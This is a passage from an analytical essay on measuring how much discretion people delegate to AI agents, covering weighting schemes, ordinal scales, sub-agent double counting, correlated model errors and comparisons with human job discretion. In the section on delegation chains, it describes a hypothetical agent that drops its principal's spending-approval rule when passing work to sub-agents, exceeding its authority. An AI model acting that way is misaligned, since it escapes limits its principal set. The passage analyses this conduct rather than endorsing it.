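Banks and payment companies could report how much money agents handle, at least where they can tell that an agent made the payment, but these sums can mislead. *Transparency in Measurement* (2016), a chapter on scoring the powers of regional governments, warns that the money passing through a government may not reflect its authority to tax or spend. Similarly, a payroll agent might send €5 million a month to a fixed list of employees without choosing anything. In an average weighted by money, that one agent could pull the national figure towards zero. The figure would correctly describe how much discretion agents have over a typical euro, but readers might think people had tightened control. Turnover can also inflate the sums. A trading agent that invests the same €1,000 five hundred times a day would count as €500,000, so the largest sum at risk at any one time would be a better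 measure.

An agent often affects many more people than use it. A hiring agent may have one user but affect 5,000 applicants, who would appear only in the firm's own records. A headcount also leaves out how much each person has at stake, so 2,000 visitors who see a new website menu would count over thirty times as much as 60 business owners waiting for loans.

Possible loss comes closest to what people usually mean by stakes. Insurance cover, contract values and firms' risk assessments could help to estimate it, but they mostly reflect what the agent's owner could lose. If a landlord's agent wrongly rejects a tenant, the tenant may lose far more than the landlord. The largest estimates would also dominate the result. One agent on an electricity grid might outweigh a million others, and the national figure would then depend on a guess about the losses from a blackout. Broad bands of weights,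 such as 1, 10 and 100, would limit this effect but would treat large and enormous losses alike.

Irreversibility is easier to observe, since a scorer can often tell from an agent's tools whether it can send emails, pay out money or delete files. But it is a poor weight on its own, because an emailed birthday greeting would count as much as the sale of a house. It would be more useful as an adjustment to possible loss. If a bank could recover €400,000 of a mistaken €500,000 payment, the stake would be €100,000.

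### Why expected harm is a poor weight

Risk managers often calculate expected harm by multiplying the size of a possible loss by its probability. Weighting deployments by expected harm would count discretion twice, because an agent's discretion affects how likely it is to cause harm.

Suppose two purchasing agents could each lose €100,000. The first has a discretion score of 0.2 and a 2% chance of a serious mistake, and the second has a score of 0.6 and a 6% chance. Weighting by possible loss counts them equally and gives an average score of 0.40. Weighting by expected harm, €2,000 for the first and €6,000 for the second, gives an average of 0.50. The extra 0.10 comes entirely from giving more weight to the agent with more discretion.

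The error is worse in a total. If both principals increase their agent's discretion by half, and the risk of a mistake rises in proportion, the total weighted by possible loss grows by 50%. The total weighted by expected harm grows by 125%, because both the weight and the score have risen by half. A model that made mistakes half as often would cause the opposite error, halving the total weighted by expected harm even if people delegated exactly as before.

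Possible loss can also lead to double counting if the statistician calculates it after applying the agent's limits. Suppose a shop has a purchasing budget of €1 million and lets its agent spend up to €5,000 without approval. The spending limit already lowers the discretion score. If it also cut the stake from €1 million to €5,000, it would count twice. The weight should therefore reflect what the task puts at risk, leaving the score to reflect how much of the task the agent controls. A right of appeal should likewise count in either the weight or the score, but not both.

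### Do high-stakes agents get more latitude?

Whether weighting raises or lowers the average depends on how stakes and discretion vary together. With $\bar{d}$ for the unweighted mean, $\bar{w}$ for the mean weight and $\bar{d}_w$ for the weighted mean:

$$\bar{d}_w = \frac{\sum w_i d_i}{\sum w_i} = \bar{d} + \frac{\operatorname{cov}(w,d)}{\bar{w}}$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the number of deployments shows why. The top becomes the mean of the products $w_i d_i$, which equals $\bar{w}\bar{d} + \operatorname{cov}(w,d)$ by the definition of covariance. The bottom becomes $\bar{w}$, and dividing by it gives the result.

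If principals give agents less discretion when more is at stake, the covariance between stakes and discretion is negative and the weighted mean is lower than the unweighted one. The weighted mean is higher if they give high-stakes agents more discretion. If stakes and discretion are unrelated, weighting doesn't change the mean, however unequal the stakes. The unit of the weight doesn't matter, because changing euros to cents multiplies both the covariance and the mean weight by 100.

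Postwar American laws seem to have delegated less authority on subjects that drew more public attention. Lavertu (2013), in *Public Attention and Statutory Delegation of Executive-Branch Policymaking Discretion*, linked 247 of Epstein and O'Halloran's laws to Gallup polls that asked people to name the country's most important problem. On average, 36% of provisions delegated authority in laws on subjects that few people usually named, compared with 25% on subjects that usually drew more attention and only 7% on macroeconomic policy. If the low- and high-attention groups each made up half the laws, counting the high-attention laws three times as much would lower the mean from about 31% to 28%.

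Public attention is only a rough proxy for stakes, since a law can matter greatly without interesting many voters. Lavertu also found that the pattern came mainly from lasting differences between subjects, and much less from changes in attention to the same subject. If AI agents showed a similar pattern, weighting would mostly shift the average towards the kinds of task where people allow the least discretion.

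The evidence on agents themselves doesn't show whether the covariance is positive or negative. When Anthropic plotted its risk and autonomy scores, few groups of actions scored high on both, but few groups were high-risk in the first place, so this would be expected even if the two scores were unrelated. The riskiest group that the company lists, which involved hiding code that steals access keys, scored 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy, though many such cases were probably security tests. Anthropic expects agents that combine high risk with high autonomy to become more common, which would raise the covariance.

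### An example with errands and loans

Suppose an economy has only two kinds of agent. Errand agents book tables and order groceries, and each has a stake of 1. Lending agents decide on loans, and each has a stake of 100. Between the two years, people give errand agents less discretion and lending agents twice as much.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Errand agents | 900 | 9,700 |
| Their discretion score | 0.50 | 0.40 |
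| Lending agents | 100 | 300 |
| Their discretion score | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Count-weighted mean | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Stake-weighted mean | 0.13 | 0.25 |

The count-weighted mean in the first year is (900 × 0.50 + 100 × 0.10) / 1,000, or 0.46. In the second year it is (9,700 × 0.40 + 300 × 0.20) / 10,000, or 0.39. For the stake-weighted mean, each lending agent counts a hundred times:

$$\text{Year 1: } \frac{900 \times 1 \times 0.50 + 100 \times 100 \times 0.10}{900 \times 1 + 100 \times 100} = \frac{1{,}450}{10{,}900} \approx 0.13$$

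$$\text{Year 2: } \frac{9{,}700 \times 1 \times 0.40 + 300 \times 100 \times 0.20}{9{,}700 \times 1 + 300 \times 100} = \frac{9{,}880}{39{,}700} \approx 0.25$$

Of the count-weighted and stake-weighted means, one falls by about a seventh and the other nearly doubles. Errand agents make up at least 90% of deployments in both years, so they mostly determine the count-weighted mean. Lending agents carry 92% of the stake weight in the first year and 76% in the second, so they have more influence on the stake-weighted mean. A separate calculation is needed to find how much of each change comes from altered permissions and how much from the changed mix of agents.

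The identity gives the same answers. In the first year, the covariance is −3.56 and the mean weight is 10.9, so weighting lowers the average by 0.33, from 0.46 to 0.13. In the second year, the covariance is −0.58 and the mean weight is 3.97, so weighting lowers it by only 0.15, from 0.39 to 0.25. Lending agents still have less latitude than errand agents, but the gap has shrunk from 0.40 to 0.20.

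The weighted mean rises whenever a lending agent counts for more than about four errand agents, so the direction of the change hardly depends on whether the right ratio is 100. The mean rises from 0.29 to 0.35 with a ratio of 10, and from 0.10 to 0.21 with a ratio of 1,000. The levels depend heavily on the ratio, but a statistician who doubts her stake weights can still report the direction with some confidence if she has tried a wide range of them.

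### What weights did to three established measures

Clinton and Lapinski (2006), in *Measuring Legislative Accomplishment, 1877–1994*, scored the significance of all 37,766 public statutes that Congress passed in that period. They considered defining significance directly, such as by how many people a law affects or how much existing law it changes, but concluded that no such definition would work in practice. The experts they consulted also disagreed with each other. For 1981, one list of important laws had two entries and another had six.

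They therefore combined 20 lists and other sources that single out notable laws. In their model, the chance that source $i$ mentions law $t$ is

$$\Pr(y_{ti}=1) = F(\beta_i z_t - \alpha_i)$$

where $z_t$ is the law's significance, $\alpha_i$ reflects how selective the source is, and $\beta_i$ is how sharply it distinguishes important laws from minor ones. The function $F$ turns the result into a probability. A mention by an author who picked only 16 laws from 72 years raises a law's score more than a mention in a list of 2,282. Since the sources mentioned fewer than a tenth of the laws, the model also used features such as the number of pages about a law in the record of Congress's proceedings.

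The Civil Rights Act of 1964 scored 1.86 and the weaker act of 1957 scored 1.10. A law that extended a civil rights commission by a year and compensated a soldier's widow scored −1.49. These scores rank the laws sensibly but wouldn't work directly as stake weights, because some are negative and the zero point is arbitrary. The 1964 act would count 1.7 times as much as the 1957 act if the published scores were the weights. Adding 3 to every score would keep the ranking but reduce that ratio to 1.2.

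For each Congress, Clinton and Lapinski added up the significance scores of the laws above a threshold. The result correlated very highly with a simple count of those laws, because the top laws had similar scores. The choice of threshold mattered more, with a correlation of 0.87 between sums based on the top 500 laws and sums based on the top 3,500. A panel of insurers, regulators and consumer groups could rate types of AI agent deployment in the same way, but a simple count might not track the weighted sum as closely, because possible losses can differ by a factor of a million.

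Weights made a much larger difference in data from V-Dem, a research project that scores how democratic countries are on a scale from 0 to 1. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) used the same country scores to calculate the world average for 2025 in four ways.

| Weight | Level in 2025 | Fall from peak |
|---|---|---|
| Each country equally | Back to 1995 | 10%, from 0.41 in 2012 |
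| Population | Back to 1978 | 30%, from 0.39 in 2003 |
| Territory | Back to 1989 | Not stated |
| Economic output (GDP) | Lowest in over 50 years | Over 36%, from 0.60 in 2000 |

All four measures show a decline, but they differ greatly on its size and on when the level was last this low. The covariance identity helps explain the difference. In 2000, the GDP-weighted average was 0.60, while the country average never exceeded 0.41, so large economies were much more democratic than the average country. By 2025, both averages were between 0.37 and 0.39, and the gap had almost closed. Democratic decline in large economies and faster growth in autocratic ones would both narrow it. Nord and colleagues attribute the sharp drop from 2024 to 2025 to the United States. A change in one large economy can strongly affect a GDP-weighted series, much as a change at one large bank would affect a loss-weighted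 series for AI agents.

The averages can also diverge within a region. In East Asia and the Pacific, the country average has been fairly stable since the mid-2000s, while the population-weighted average has slowly fallen to its 1998 level. Small states such as Fiji and Timor-Leste became more democratic as Indonesia and the Philippines became less so.

The Regional Authority Index, which measures the powers of regional governments, generally leaves out levels of government whose regions have an average population below 150,000, with exceptions for places such as Greenland (Hooghe, Marks and colleagues, *Measuring Regional Authority*, 2016). In effect, this gives the excluded levels a weight of zero. When regions at the same level have different powers, the index weights each region's score by its share of the national population.

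Weighting by population greatly reduces the influence of small regions with unusual powers. In the coding scheme in *Online Appendix* (Hooghe and Marks, 2016), a region can score at most 24 points. Greenland has about 1% of the people in the Danish kingdom, so it can add at most about 0.24 points to the national score, which peaked at 10.19 between 1950 and 2006. If a country had nine ordinary regions that each scored 8 and one tiny autonomous region that scored 20, its average would be 9.2 with equal weights. If the tiny region had 1% of the population, the population-weighted average would be 8.1.

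Population weights are reasonable for describing the regional government that a typical citizen lives under, but they mean that Greenland's autonomy has almost no effect on the Danish figure. Similarly, a laboratory agent with wide discretion over dangerous materials but few users would have almost no effect on an index of AI agents weighted by the number of people affected.

### One official weight or several series

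A single official weight would make the indicator easier to use and harder to manipulate. If a statistical office published seven series, a company that wanted to look cautious could quote whichever one had fallen, and its critics whichever had risen. A government that wanted to tie a reporting duty to the indicator would also need a single figure. Each extra weight also costs money, because someone has to collect data on wages, payments or losses for every sampled deployment.

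But an official weight would build a value judgment into the formula. Somebody would have to decide how many grocery orders equal one loan, or how a parent's choice of school compares with a company's choice of supplier. People who disagreed with those decisions would have good reason to distrust the result. A combined figure can also hide opposite trends in different areas. Lapinski (2008), in *Policy Substance and Performance in American Lawmaking, 1877–1994*, showed that analysing all laws together leads to incorrect conclusions, which can be avoided by separating the laws by policy issue. Lending, medicine and software may similarly need their own series.

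The best compromise is probably to announce two headline series before anyone sees the data, one that weights all deployments equally and one that weights them by possible loss, in broad bands. The gap between the two would show whether high-stakes agents had more or less latitude than others, and fixing both in advance would make it harder to pick a convenient result. The office could test other weights in an appendix, as Hooghe, Marks and Schakel (2010) did for their index by varying the weights on regions' power within their own territory and their share in national decisions.

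The office could also publish its data in enough detail for others to apply their own weights. The Regional Authority Index publishes scores for individual regions, so researchers can recombine them. Confidentiality would probably prevent the office from publishing scores for individual AI agents, and averages for groups of agents are only a partial substitute. Suppose half the agents in a lending group handle €1,000 each with a discretion score of 0.3, and half handle €100,000 each with a score of 0.1. If the office published only the group's unweighted average of 0.20, outsiders couldn't work out the money-weighted average, which is about 0.10. AI companies would therefore have to calculate each group's average under every proposed weight before they removed the individual records.

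## How can the scores be combined into one figure?

A statistician can multiply each sampled deployment's discretion score by its stake weight and add up the results. The sum is meaningful only if a score of 0.6 represents twice as much discretion as 0.3 and no discretion is counted twice. It doesn't reflect whether agents tend to make the same mistakes, and calculating agents' share of all discretion would also require a comparable figure for people.

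### Scores that only rank

Whether the mean autonomy rating rises or falls can depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Suppose two agents are both rated 5 out of 10 in the first year, then 2 and 7 in the second. The mean falls from 5 to 4.5. But these ratings only put agents in order and don't fix the distance between levels, so squaring every rating would be just as valid. The mean of the squares rises from 25 to 26.5.

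The answer depends on whether the step from 5 up to 7 is larger than the step from 5 down to 2. The steps are 2 and 3 on the original scale, but 24 and 21 after the scores are squared. If 7 is the level at which agents stop asking before they spend money, the squared scale may be better.

To see when the scale matters, let $g(k)$ be the value that the statistician assigns to level $k$, and $P_k$ the share of agents with a rating of $k$ or higher. The mean is then

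$$\bar{g} = g(1) + \sum_{k=2}^{10} \left[g(k) - g(k-1)\right] P_k$$

The mean counts each step up the scale in proportion to $P_k$, the share of agents at level $k$ or above. If no $P_k$ falls from one year to the next, the mean can't fall either, whatever the size of the steps. Statisticians call this condition stochastic dominance. A change in two agents' scores from {5, 5} to {5, 7} meets the condition, but a change from {5, 5} to {2, 7} does not, because the share of agents at 3 or above drops from 100% to 50%, even though the share at 6 or above rises from zero to 50%.

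Research on happiness has the same difficulty, since surveys ask people whether they are "very", "pretty" or "not too" happy. Bond and Lang (2019) argue in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* that in large samples, the estimated distributions for two groups almost always cross, so some order-preserving transformation will reverse the ranking of their averages. For instance, whether men have become happier relative to women depends on whether happiness follows a normal or a log-normal distribution. They examined nine prominent areas of happiness research and found that the data did not meet the conditions for ranking groups without such assumptions.

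With millions of AI agents, the distributions for two years would probably cross too, as some people tightened their agents' limits and others loosened them. *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* (Kaiser and Vendrik, 2020) examines how much such reversals matter. For AI agents, that should depend on how strange a scale has to be to reverse the trend. There is good reason to doubt a trend that would reverse if the steps at the top were only slightly larger, but not one that would reverse only if the step from 9 to 10 outweighed all the others combined.

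A total requires a scale with a true zero, whereas an average does not. On a scale from 1 to 10, ten agents rated 1 add up to as much as one agent rated 10, although the ten may do nothing but follow explicit instructions. If the scale ran from 0 to 9, the ten would add nothing to the total. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2008) gives a similar example, in which an index combines temperature and humidity after dividing each by the leading country's value. From 2003 to 2004, one country's index rises slightly if the temperatures are in Celsius and falls slightly if they are in Fahrenheit, because the two scales have different zeros.

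Epstein and O'Halloran's formula has a meaningful zero, since a law that delegates nothing scores 0, but the spacing of the scores above zero is a convention. A move from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as much as one from 0.8 to 0.9, and nobody has shown that the two add the same amount of discretion.

The simplest remedy is to publish the share of agents, or of stake weight, above a threshold with a concrete meaning, such as permission to spend more than €1,000 without approval. This requires no assumption about the distances between scores. But a single threshold misses every change that doesn't cross it. If people raised a million agents' limits from €100 to €900, the share would stay the same. The statistician should publish several thresholds, or the whole distribution for each year, and say whether one year's distribution dominates another's.

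### Hidden trade-offs

An ordinary average also lets a high score on one indicator make up for low scores on others. In another example from the OECD handbook, one country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators, and a second scores 6 on all of them. Both average 6. The geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the four scores multiplied together, is 2.1 for the first and 6 for the second.

The geometric mean would work badly for discretion, however. A single score of zero makes the result zero, and 25 of the 257 postwar laws scored zero. It also gives the uneven country the lower figure, which makes sense if the indicators measure achievements. But if the four numbers measured agents' discretion in lending, medicine, software and shopping, discretion concentrated in lending might be more worrying than the same amount spread evenly. Reporting a separate figure for each sector avoids having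 to choose how to combine them.

In *Mashup Indices of Development*, the economist Martin Ravallion (2011) criticises indices whose producers can choose the components and weights almost freely. He contrasts them with GDP, which uses market prices as weights and has a body of economic theory behind it. His main example is the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy. From its 2010 formula, he calculated how much national income per person a country could give up for an extra year of life expectancy without lowering its score. The answer was about \$0.50 a year in Zimbabwe and almost \$9,000 in the richest countries. He doubts that the designers intended this.

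Discretion has no market price, so an index of AI delegation would be closer to the indices that Ravallion criticises than to GDP. Its trade-offs are at least easy to state. If the weights are possible losses, an agent with a score of 0.1 over €1 million counts as much as an agent with full discretion, scored 1, over €100,000. A bank might accept this equivalence and its customers reject it. Publishing a few such comparisons would let readers object to the weights before relying on the index.

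Each agent's score involves similar choices. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, calculate an agent's overall autonomy as a weighted sum of four parts: how independently it forms beliefs, how often it acts outside human approval, how far its objectives differ from its supervisor's, and how often it contacts other agents on its own initiative. The weights can be any positive numbers that add up to 1. Their theorem about accountability holds for all such weights, but the choice of weights could determine whether a yearly series rises or falls. With equal weights, an agent that scores 0.8 for acting outside approval and 0.2 on each of the other parts has an overall score of 0.35, below an agent that scores 0.4 on every part. If acting outside approval gets half the weight, the first agent's score rises to 0.50, above the second's 0.40.

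Overlapping components can also count the same thing twice. The OECD handbook discusses an index of business technology that includes both the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website, two indicators with a correlation of 0.88. It warns against reducing weights on the basis of correlation alone, because correlated indicators may still measure different things. For AI agents, a rule that a person must approve every payment and a rule that the agent can't pay on its own state the same constraint. A spending cap and an approval rule may often occur together because cautious firms use both, but they restrict the agent in different ways and should both count.

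The usual safeguard is to recalculate the index with other components, weights and formulas. Producers often report only that the versions correlate highly, which Ravallion considers weak reassurance. The World Bank's ranking of countries by ease of doing business had a correlation of 0.98 with an alternative version, yet one country moved from about 50th place to 80th. The relevant test for a series on AI agents is whether the year-to-year change has the same sign in every reasonable version. If it doesn't, the statistician should publish the components as a dashboard, without a combined figure for that year.

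### Agents that delegate to other agents

An agent can receive discretion from another agent as well as directly from a person or an organisation. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis et al., 2026) describes systems in which an "orchestrator" agent receives a broad objective and assigns parts of it to specialised agents. Adding up the discretion of all the agents can then count the same discretion several times.

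For example, a company gives an agent a purchasing task worth €1,000, with a discretion score of 0.5. This adds 500 units to the total. The agent splits the task into four parts worth €250 each and hands them to four other agents, also with scores of 0.5. Each part adds 125 units, so the total rises to 1,000, although the company granted only 500.

National accountants solved a similar problem long ago. If a miller sells flour for €1 and a baker turns it into a loaf that sells for €3, the two firms' gross output is €4, but consumers have received only €3 worth of bread. GDP therefore counts value added, which is €1 for the miller (ignoring the cost of the grain) and €2 for the baker. A net measure of discretion would likewise credit each agent with what it receives minus what it passes on. The result for the €1,000 task depends on how much latitude the first agent gives the other four:

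| Score of the four sub-agents | Discretion they hold | Gross sum | First agent's net discretion | Net sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 200 | 700 | 300 | 500 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 1,000 | 0 | 500 |
| 0.8 | 800 | 1,300 | −300 | 500 |

The net sum is always 500, because whatever one agent passes on, another receives. This removes the double counting, but it also hides a problem in the last row. The company might have required approval for any purchase above €100, and the first agent might have left this rule out of its instructions to the others. The four sub-agents then hold 800 units, 300 more than the company granted. The first agent's net score of −300 cancels out this excess in the sum, even though the sub-agents really have the extra discretion. A firm's value added can also be negative, but that reflects a real loss, because its inputs cost more than its output sells for.

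Whether the extra discretion is real depends on how the limit is enforced. If the company's payment system blocks purchases above €100, the sub-agents can't make them, whatever their instructions, and a score of 0.8 is too high. If the limit existed only in the first agent's instructions, it no longer binds the sub-agents. If the company allowed the first agent to set the rules for the others, the original score of 0.5 was too low. Otherwise, the agent has exceeded its authority. The best solution is to publish the 500 units as discretion granted and the 300 separately, as discretion that agents created without permission.

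Calculating net discretion requires records of which agent gave work to which, and API logs may not contain them. A simpler method would score only the grants that people and organisations make to agents. It would also give 500 in all three rows, but it would never detect the missing approval rule.

The gross sum is still useful because dividing it by the net sum shows how many layers of delegation a typical task passes through. On its own, it could mislead badly, since a software update that made agents split up their work more often could double it without any person granting more authority. The net measure has a different bias, because it leaves out a coordinating agent's choice of which agents do the work. Trumpler and colleagues regard coordination as the form of delegated authority with the most influence over a system, yet the coordinating agent in the middle row gets a net figure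 of zero. Net figures are therefore better for a society-wide total than for ranking individual agents.

Counting both agents in a connected pair is not always double counting. When a traveller's agent books a €300 room from a hotel's pricing agent, two people have delegated two different decisions, which room to book and what to charge, so both belong in the total. But weighting agents by the money they handle would count the same €300 twice. Weighting each agent by what its own principal could lose avoids this.

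### Agents that make the same mistakes

Suppose ten firms let AI agents screen job applicants, and each agent wrongly rejects 20% of good candidates. If the agents make their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten reject the same good candidate is about one in ten million. If all ten firms use the same model and it always makes the same mistakes, the chance is 20%, even though the total discretion is the same.

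Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalised this problem, known as algorithmic monoculture, in 2021. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), they showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still make society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would, because the failures coincide. However, the same paper reports that Peng and Garg (2024) found that monoculture can help applicants identify viable matches, while making outcomes much more variable for people at high risk. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examines the problem in current models by simulating a labour market in which firms screen CVs with the same or different language models.

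A standard formula from survey statistics shows how quickly correlation reduces the benefit of numbers. If the errors of $N$ agents each have variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average error is $\sigma^2[1 + (N-1)\rho]/N$. The average of $N_{\text{eff}}$ independent agents would have variance $\sigma^2/N_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent agents:

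$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

As $N$ grows, this approaches $1/\rho$. A million agents with a correlation of 0.1 therefore spread risk only about as well as ten independent ones.

Suppose each of those million agents has a 1% chance of losing €100 on a given day. The expected loss is €1 million whether or not the errors are correlated, but the standard deviation is about €10,000 if they are independent and about €3.1 million if their correlation is 0.1. A sum of stakes and discretion scores is the same in both cases because it counts each agent separately and leaves out the correlation between them.

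Several recent studies have estimated the effective number for language models that judge the same items. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Five of them were already worth nearly two, and the formula implies that adding more similar models could never raise the total above about 2.6. Repeated ratings from a single model add even less. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an item by the same model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

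Models from different companies also seem to make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. The paper suggests that the companies train on much of the same internet text, fine-tune their models in similar ways and use similar architectures. It also warns that some models may have seen the answers to certain questions in training.

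Some of these estimates are less alarming than they look. In the forecasting study, an error is the forecast minus the outcome, and all three models face the same outcome. If yes and no were equally likely, two forecasters who independently picked random probabilities around 50%, with a standard deviation of 0.2, would have errors with a correlation of about 0.86. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models provided the equivalent of 1.6 independent evaluations, but the calculation compares their votes with a baseline in which every package is equally likely to be relevant. Five perfectly accurate models would count as a single evaluation because they would agree on every package.

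*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any such measurement depends on how one expects independent models to behave, and on which models and items one compares. The study of repeated ratings is more convincing here because it looks at variation among items with the same correct answer. For a series on AI agents, the most useful baseline is probably people in the same jobs. Loan officers make correlated mistakes too, so the question is whether replacing them with agents raises the correlation.

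The correlation across a whole society must also be far lower than in tests where every model gets the same question. An agent that orders groceries and one that approves mortgages have few chances to make the same mistake. If agents fell into 100 groups of equal size, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group and none between groups, the effective number would be about 200 rather than two. The effective number could fall if agents influenced one another. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) notes that language-model agents conform when they interact, and models their correlation as $\rho_N = cN^{-\beta}$, where $N$ is the size of the team. If $\beta$ is zero, the effective number cannot exceed $1/c$. If $c$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5, the correlation falls as the team grows, and 10,000 agents would have an effective number of about 196. The experiments used teams of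 up to 30, so they can't establish which pattern would hold for thousands.

No single correction to the total would capture all this, so it would be better to publish, beside the total, the share that depends on each underlying model. If one model ran agents with 60% of all stake-weighted discretion, readers would know how much a single flaw could affect. The statistician could add estimates of the correlation within and between models. If the other 40% were split evenly among four models, and correlations were 0.5 within a model and 0.2 between models, the average correlation would be 0.32, giving an effective number of about 3.1. Dividing the discretion equally among the five models would raise it only to 3.8. If errors on different models were unrelated, the same change would raise it from 5 to 10. A breakdown by model could therefore make a market look safer than it is when the models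 share faults.

### Comparing agents with people

Calculating agents' share of all discretion also requires a figure for the discretion people hold. The closest thing to a long-running series comes from the British Skills and Employment Survey, which asks employees how much influence they have over how hard they work, which tasks they do, how they do them and the quality standards they work to. The possible answers are "a great deal", "a fair amount", "not much" and "not much at all". In *What is Happening to Participation at Work?*, Gallie, Felstead and colleagues average each employee's four answers and count the employee as having high discretion if the average rounds to "a great deal".

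*The Decline of Employee Participation in Britain*, from the employee-involvement organisation IPA, puts the share of employees with high discretion at 62% in 1992. Gallie and colleagues report that it fell sharply until 2001, stayed at a similar level until 2012, when it was 44%, and then fell to 34% in 2024. The latest fall was steepest in associate professional, caring and sales jobs. The 2024 figures come from face-to-face interviews with 2,824 people, with a margin of error of roughly two percentage points, so chance can't explain the ten-point drop since 2012. The response rate is a greater concern, since only 32% of the people selected took part, although the researchers adjusted for differences by sex, age and occupation.

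The decline shows why a share can mislead. If agents hold 100 units of discretion and people hold 900, the agents' share is 10%. If human discretion then fell in proportion to the British series from 2012 to 2024, people would hold about 695 units, and the agents' share would rise to 12.6% without anyone delegating more to agents. Some of the discretion that employees lost may have gone to their managers, a transfer that would not change the total for people.

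Employers delegate discretion to their employees too, so adding a manager's discretion over a project to that of the staff she assigns to it would count part of it twice, as with the orchestrator and its four sub-agents. The survey doesn't record who delegated what to whom, so it can't provide the net figure. It also leaves out decisions that people make as consumers, parents or tenants, and its four-point answers only rank how much discretion people have.

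Another difficulty is that the survey records what employees perceive, while the discretion scores for agents come from instructions and permissions. The two methods can give opposite trends. From 2017 to 2024, the share of British employees who reported meetings at which they could express their views rose to 74%, but the share who thought they had a significant say in decisions affecting their work fell to 28%. A scorer who looked only at formal arrangements would have concluded that employees were gaining influence.

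In the United States, O\*NET has an item on how much freedom a job gives workers to make decisions without supervision, with five answers from "no freedom" to "a lot of freedom". Researchers could combine the averages for each occupation into a national average, weighted by employment. The item covers more occupations in more detail than the British survey can, but O\*NET updates occupations at different times, so a change in the national average may reflect old data for some jobs and new data for others.

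The most practical way to connect the two sides would be to ask people who supervise agents the British questions. They could say how much influence an agent has over which tasks it does, how it does them and the quality standards it works to. "How hard they work" has no obvious equivalent for software, so the statistician would have to drop it for employees as well. The answers would still only rank levels of influence, but people and agents would be on the same scale, and the statistician could compare the proportions with "a great deal" of influence.

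Agents make some decisions that nobody made before. Suppose a shopkeeper makes 100 pricing decisions a month, each with the same weight. An agent takes over 20 of them and adds 80 new ones, such as which regular customers should get a discount. The agent now makes 100 decisions and the shopkeeper 80, so the agent's share is 56%. But the shopkeeper has given up only 20% of her original decisions. If the agent had only added the 80 new decisions, its share would still have been 44%.

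Many apparently new decisions are narrower replacements for a broad human decision. Trumpler and colleagues mention that Walmart uses agents to negotiate with its many small suppliers. If its buyers previously offered these suppliers the same standard terms, thousands of negotiations have replaced one human decision about those terms. Counting decisions would show an enormous increase, but weighting them by contract value would not, because the contracts are worth roughly the same as before.

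For some decisions, statisticians don't need to measure human discretion. Banks could report what proportion of small-business loans an agent approved or refused without a person's agreement, and landlords' associations could do the same for tenancies. Each figure has a clear denominator, the number or value of loans or tenancies in a year. Kinds of decisions that people have never made would need a separate count, because there is no human total to divide them by.

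## Would the figure be comparable from one year to the next?

Average discretion can change from one year to the next even when no principal has changed her mind about how much latitude to give her agents, so a rise from 0.30 to 0.36 doesn't necessarily mean that people gave their agents more.

| What changes | Example | Do existing agents gain latitude? |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Cautious beginners join a service, or leave it | No |
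| Kinds of agent | Firms start using agents to negotiate with suppliers | No |
| Product defaults | A software company makes automatic approval the standard setting | Yes, but the company decided it |
| Scoring model | A new model rates vague instructions more generously | No |
| Agents' abilities | An agent becomes able to bargain with hotels | Yes, under the same instructions |

An influx of new users may have caused the dip in Claude Code's longest turns in early 2026. Changes in staff could have a similar effect within a company. Wilmers and colleagues report that a smaller share of Anthropic's hiring has been for junior technical positions. If senior staff give agents more latitude than junior staff do, this shift will raise the company's average even if no employee changes her habits. Wilmers and colleagues also followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose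 as they adopted new AI tools. Tracking how much discretion the same employees give agents would show whether individuals had loosened their control.

A new default changes how much agents may decide. If 40% of users never touch their settings, and a new default raises their agents' score from 0.3 to 0.5, the average across all users rises by 0.08. The series should include this increase but report it separately from changes that principals made themselves.

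Growth in agents' ability is harder to score. The traveller who wants four days in Lisbon for under €1,200 might give the same instruction in 2026 and 2028, but by 2028 her agent might be able to bargain with hotels and rebook the trip whenever prices fall. A score based only on her words would stay the same, although the agent would have more to decide. Price statisticians face a similar problem when a new phone costs as much as last year's but takes better pictures, so they try to estimate what the improvement is worth. A scorer could rate the traveller's instruction twice, once assuming the agent has 2026 tools and once assuming it has 2028 tools. If the scores were 0.60 and 0.68, the 0.08 difference would be the effect of the agent's greater ability.

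### Fixed and updated weights

If households switch from cheap bread to expensive bread, they spend more per loaf even though no shop has raised a price. Price statisticians therefore fix a basket of goods and compare what it costs in different years. For AI agents, the equivalent is to fix each type's share of the stake weight and let only the discretion scores change.

In the earlier example of errand and lending agents, the stake-weighted mean rose by 0.116. It would have risen by 0.083 with the first year's weights in both years, and by 0.051 with the second year's. Neither basket is more correct than the other, so a common compromise is to average the two. Let $q_k$ be the share of the stake weight held by type $k$, $d_k$ its discretion score, and $D = \sum q_k d_k$ the overall mean. With $\Delta$ for the change between the years and a bar for the average of the two years:

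$$\Delta D = \sum_k \bar{q}_k\,\Delta d_k + \sum_k \bar{d}_k\,\Delta q_k$$

The first sum is the effect of changed scores within each type, and the second is the effect of a changed mix. The two sums add up to the total change.

| | Errand agents | Lending agents | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of stake weight | 8.3% to 24.4% | 91.7% to 75.6% | |
| Discretion score | 0.50 to 0.40 | 0.10 to 0.20 | |
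| Effect of changes within types | −0.016 | 0.084 | 0.067 |
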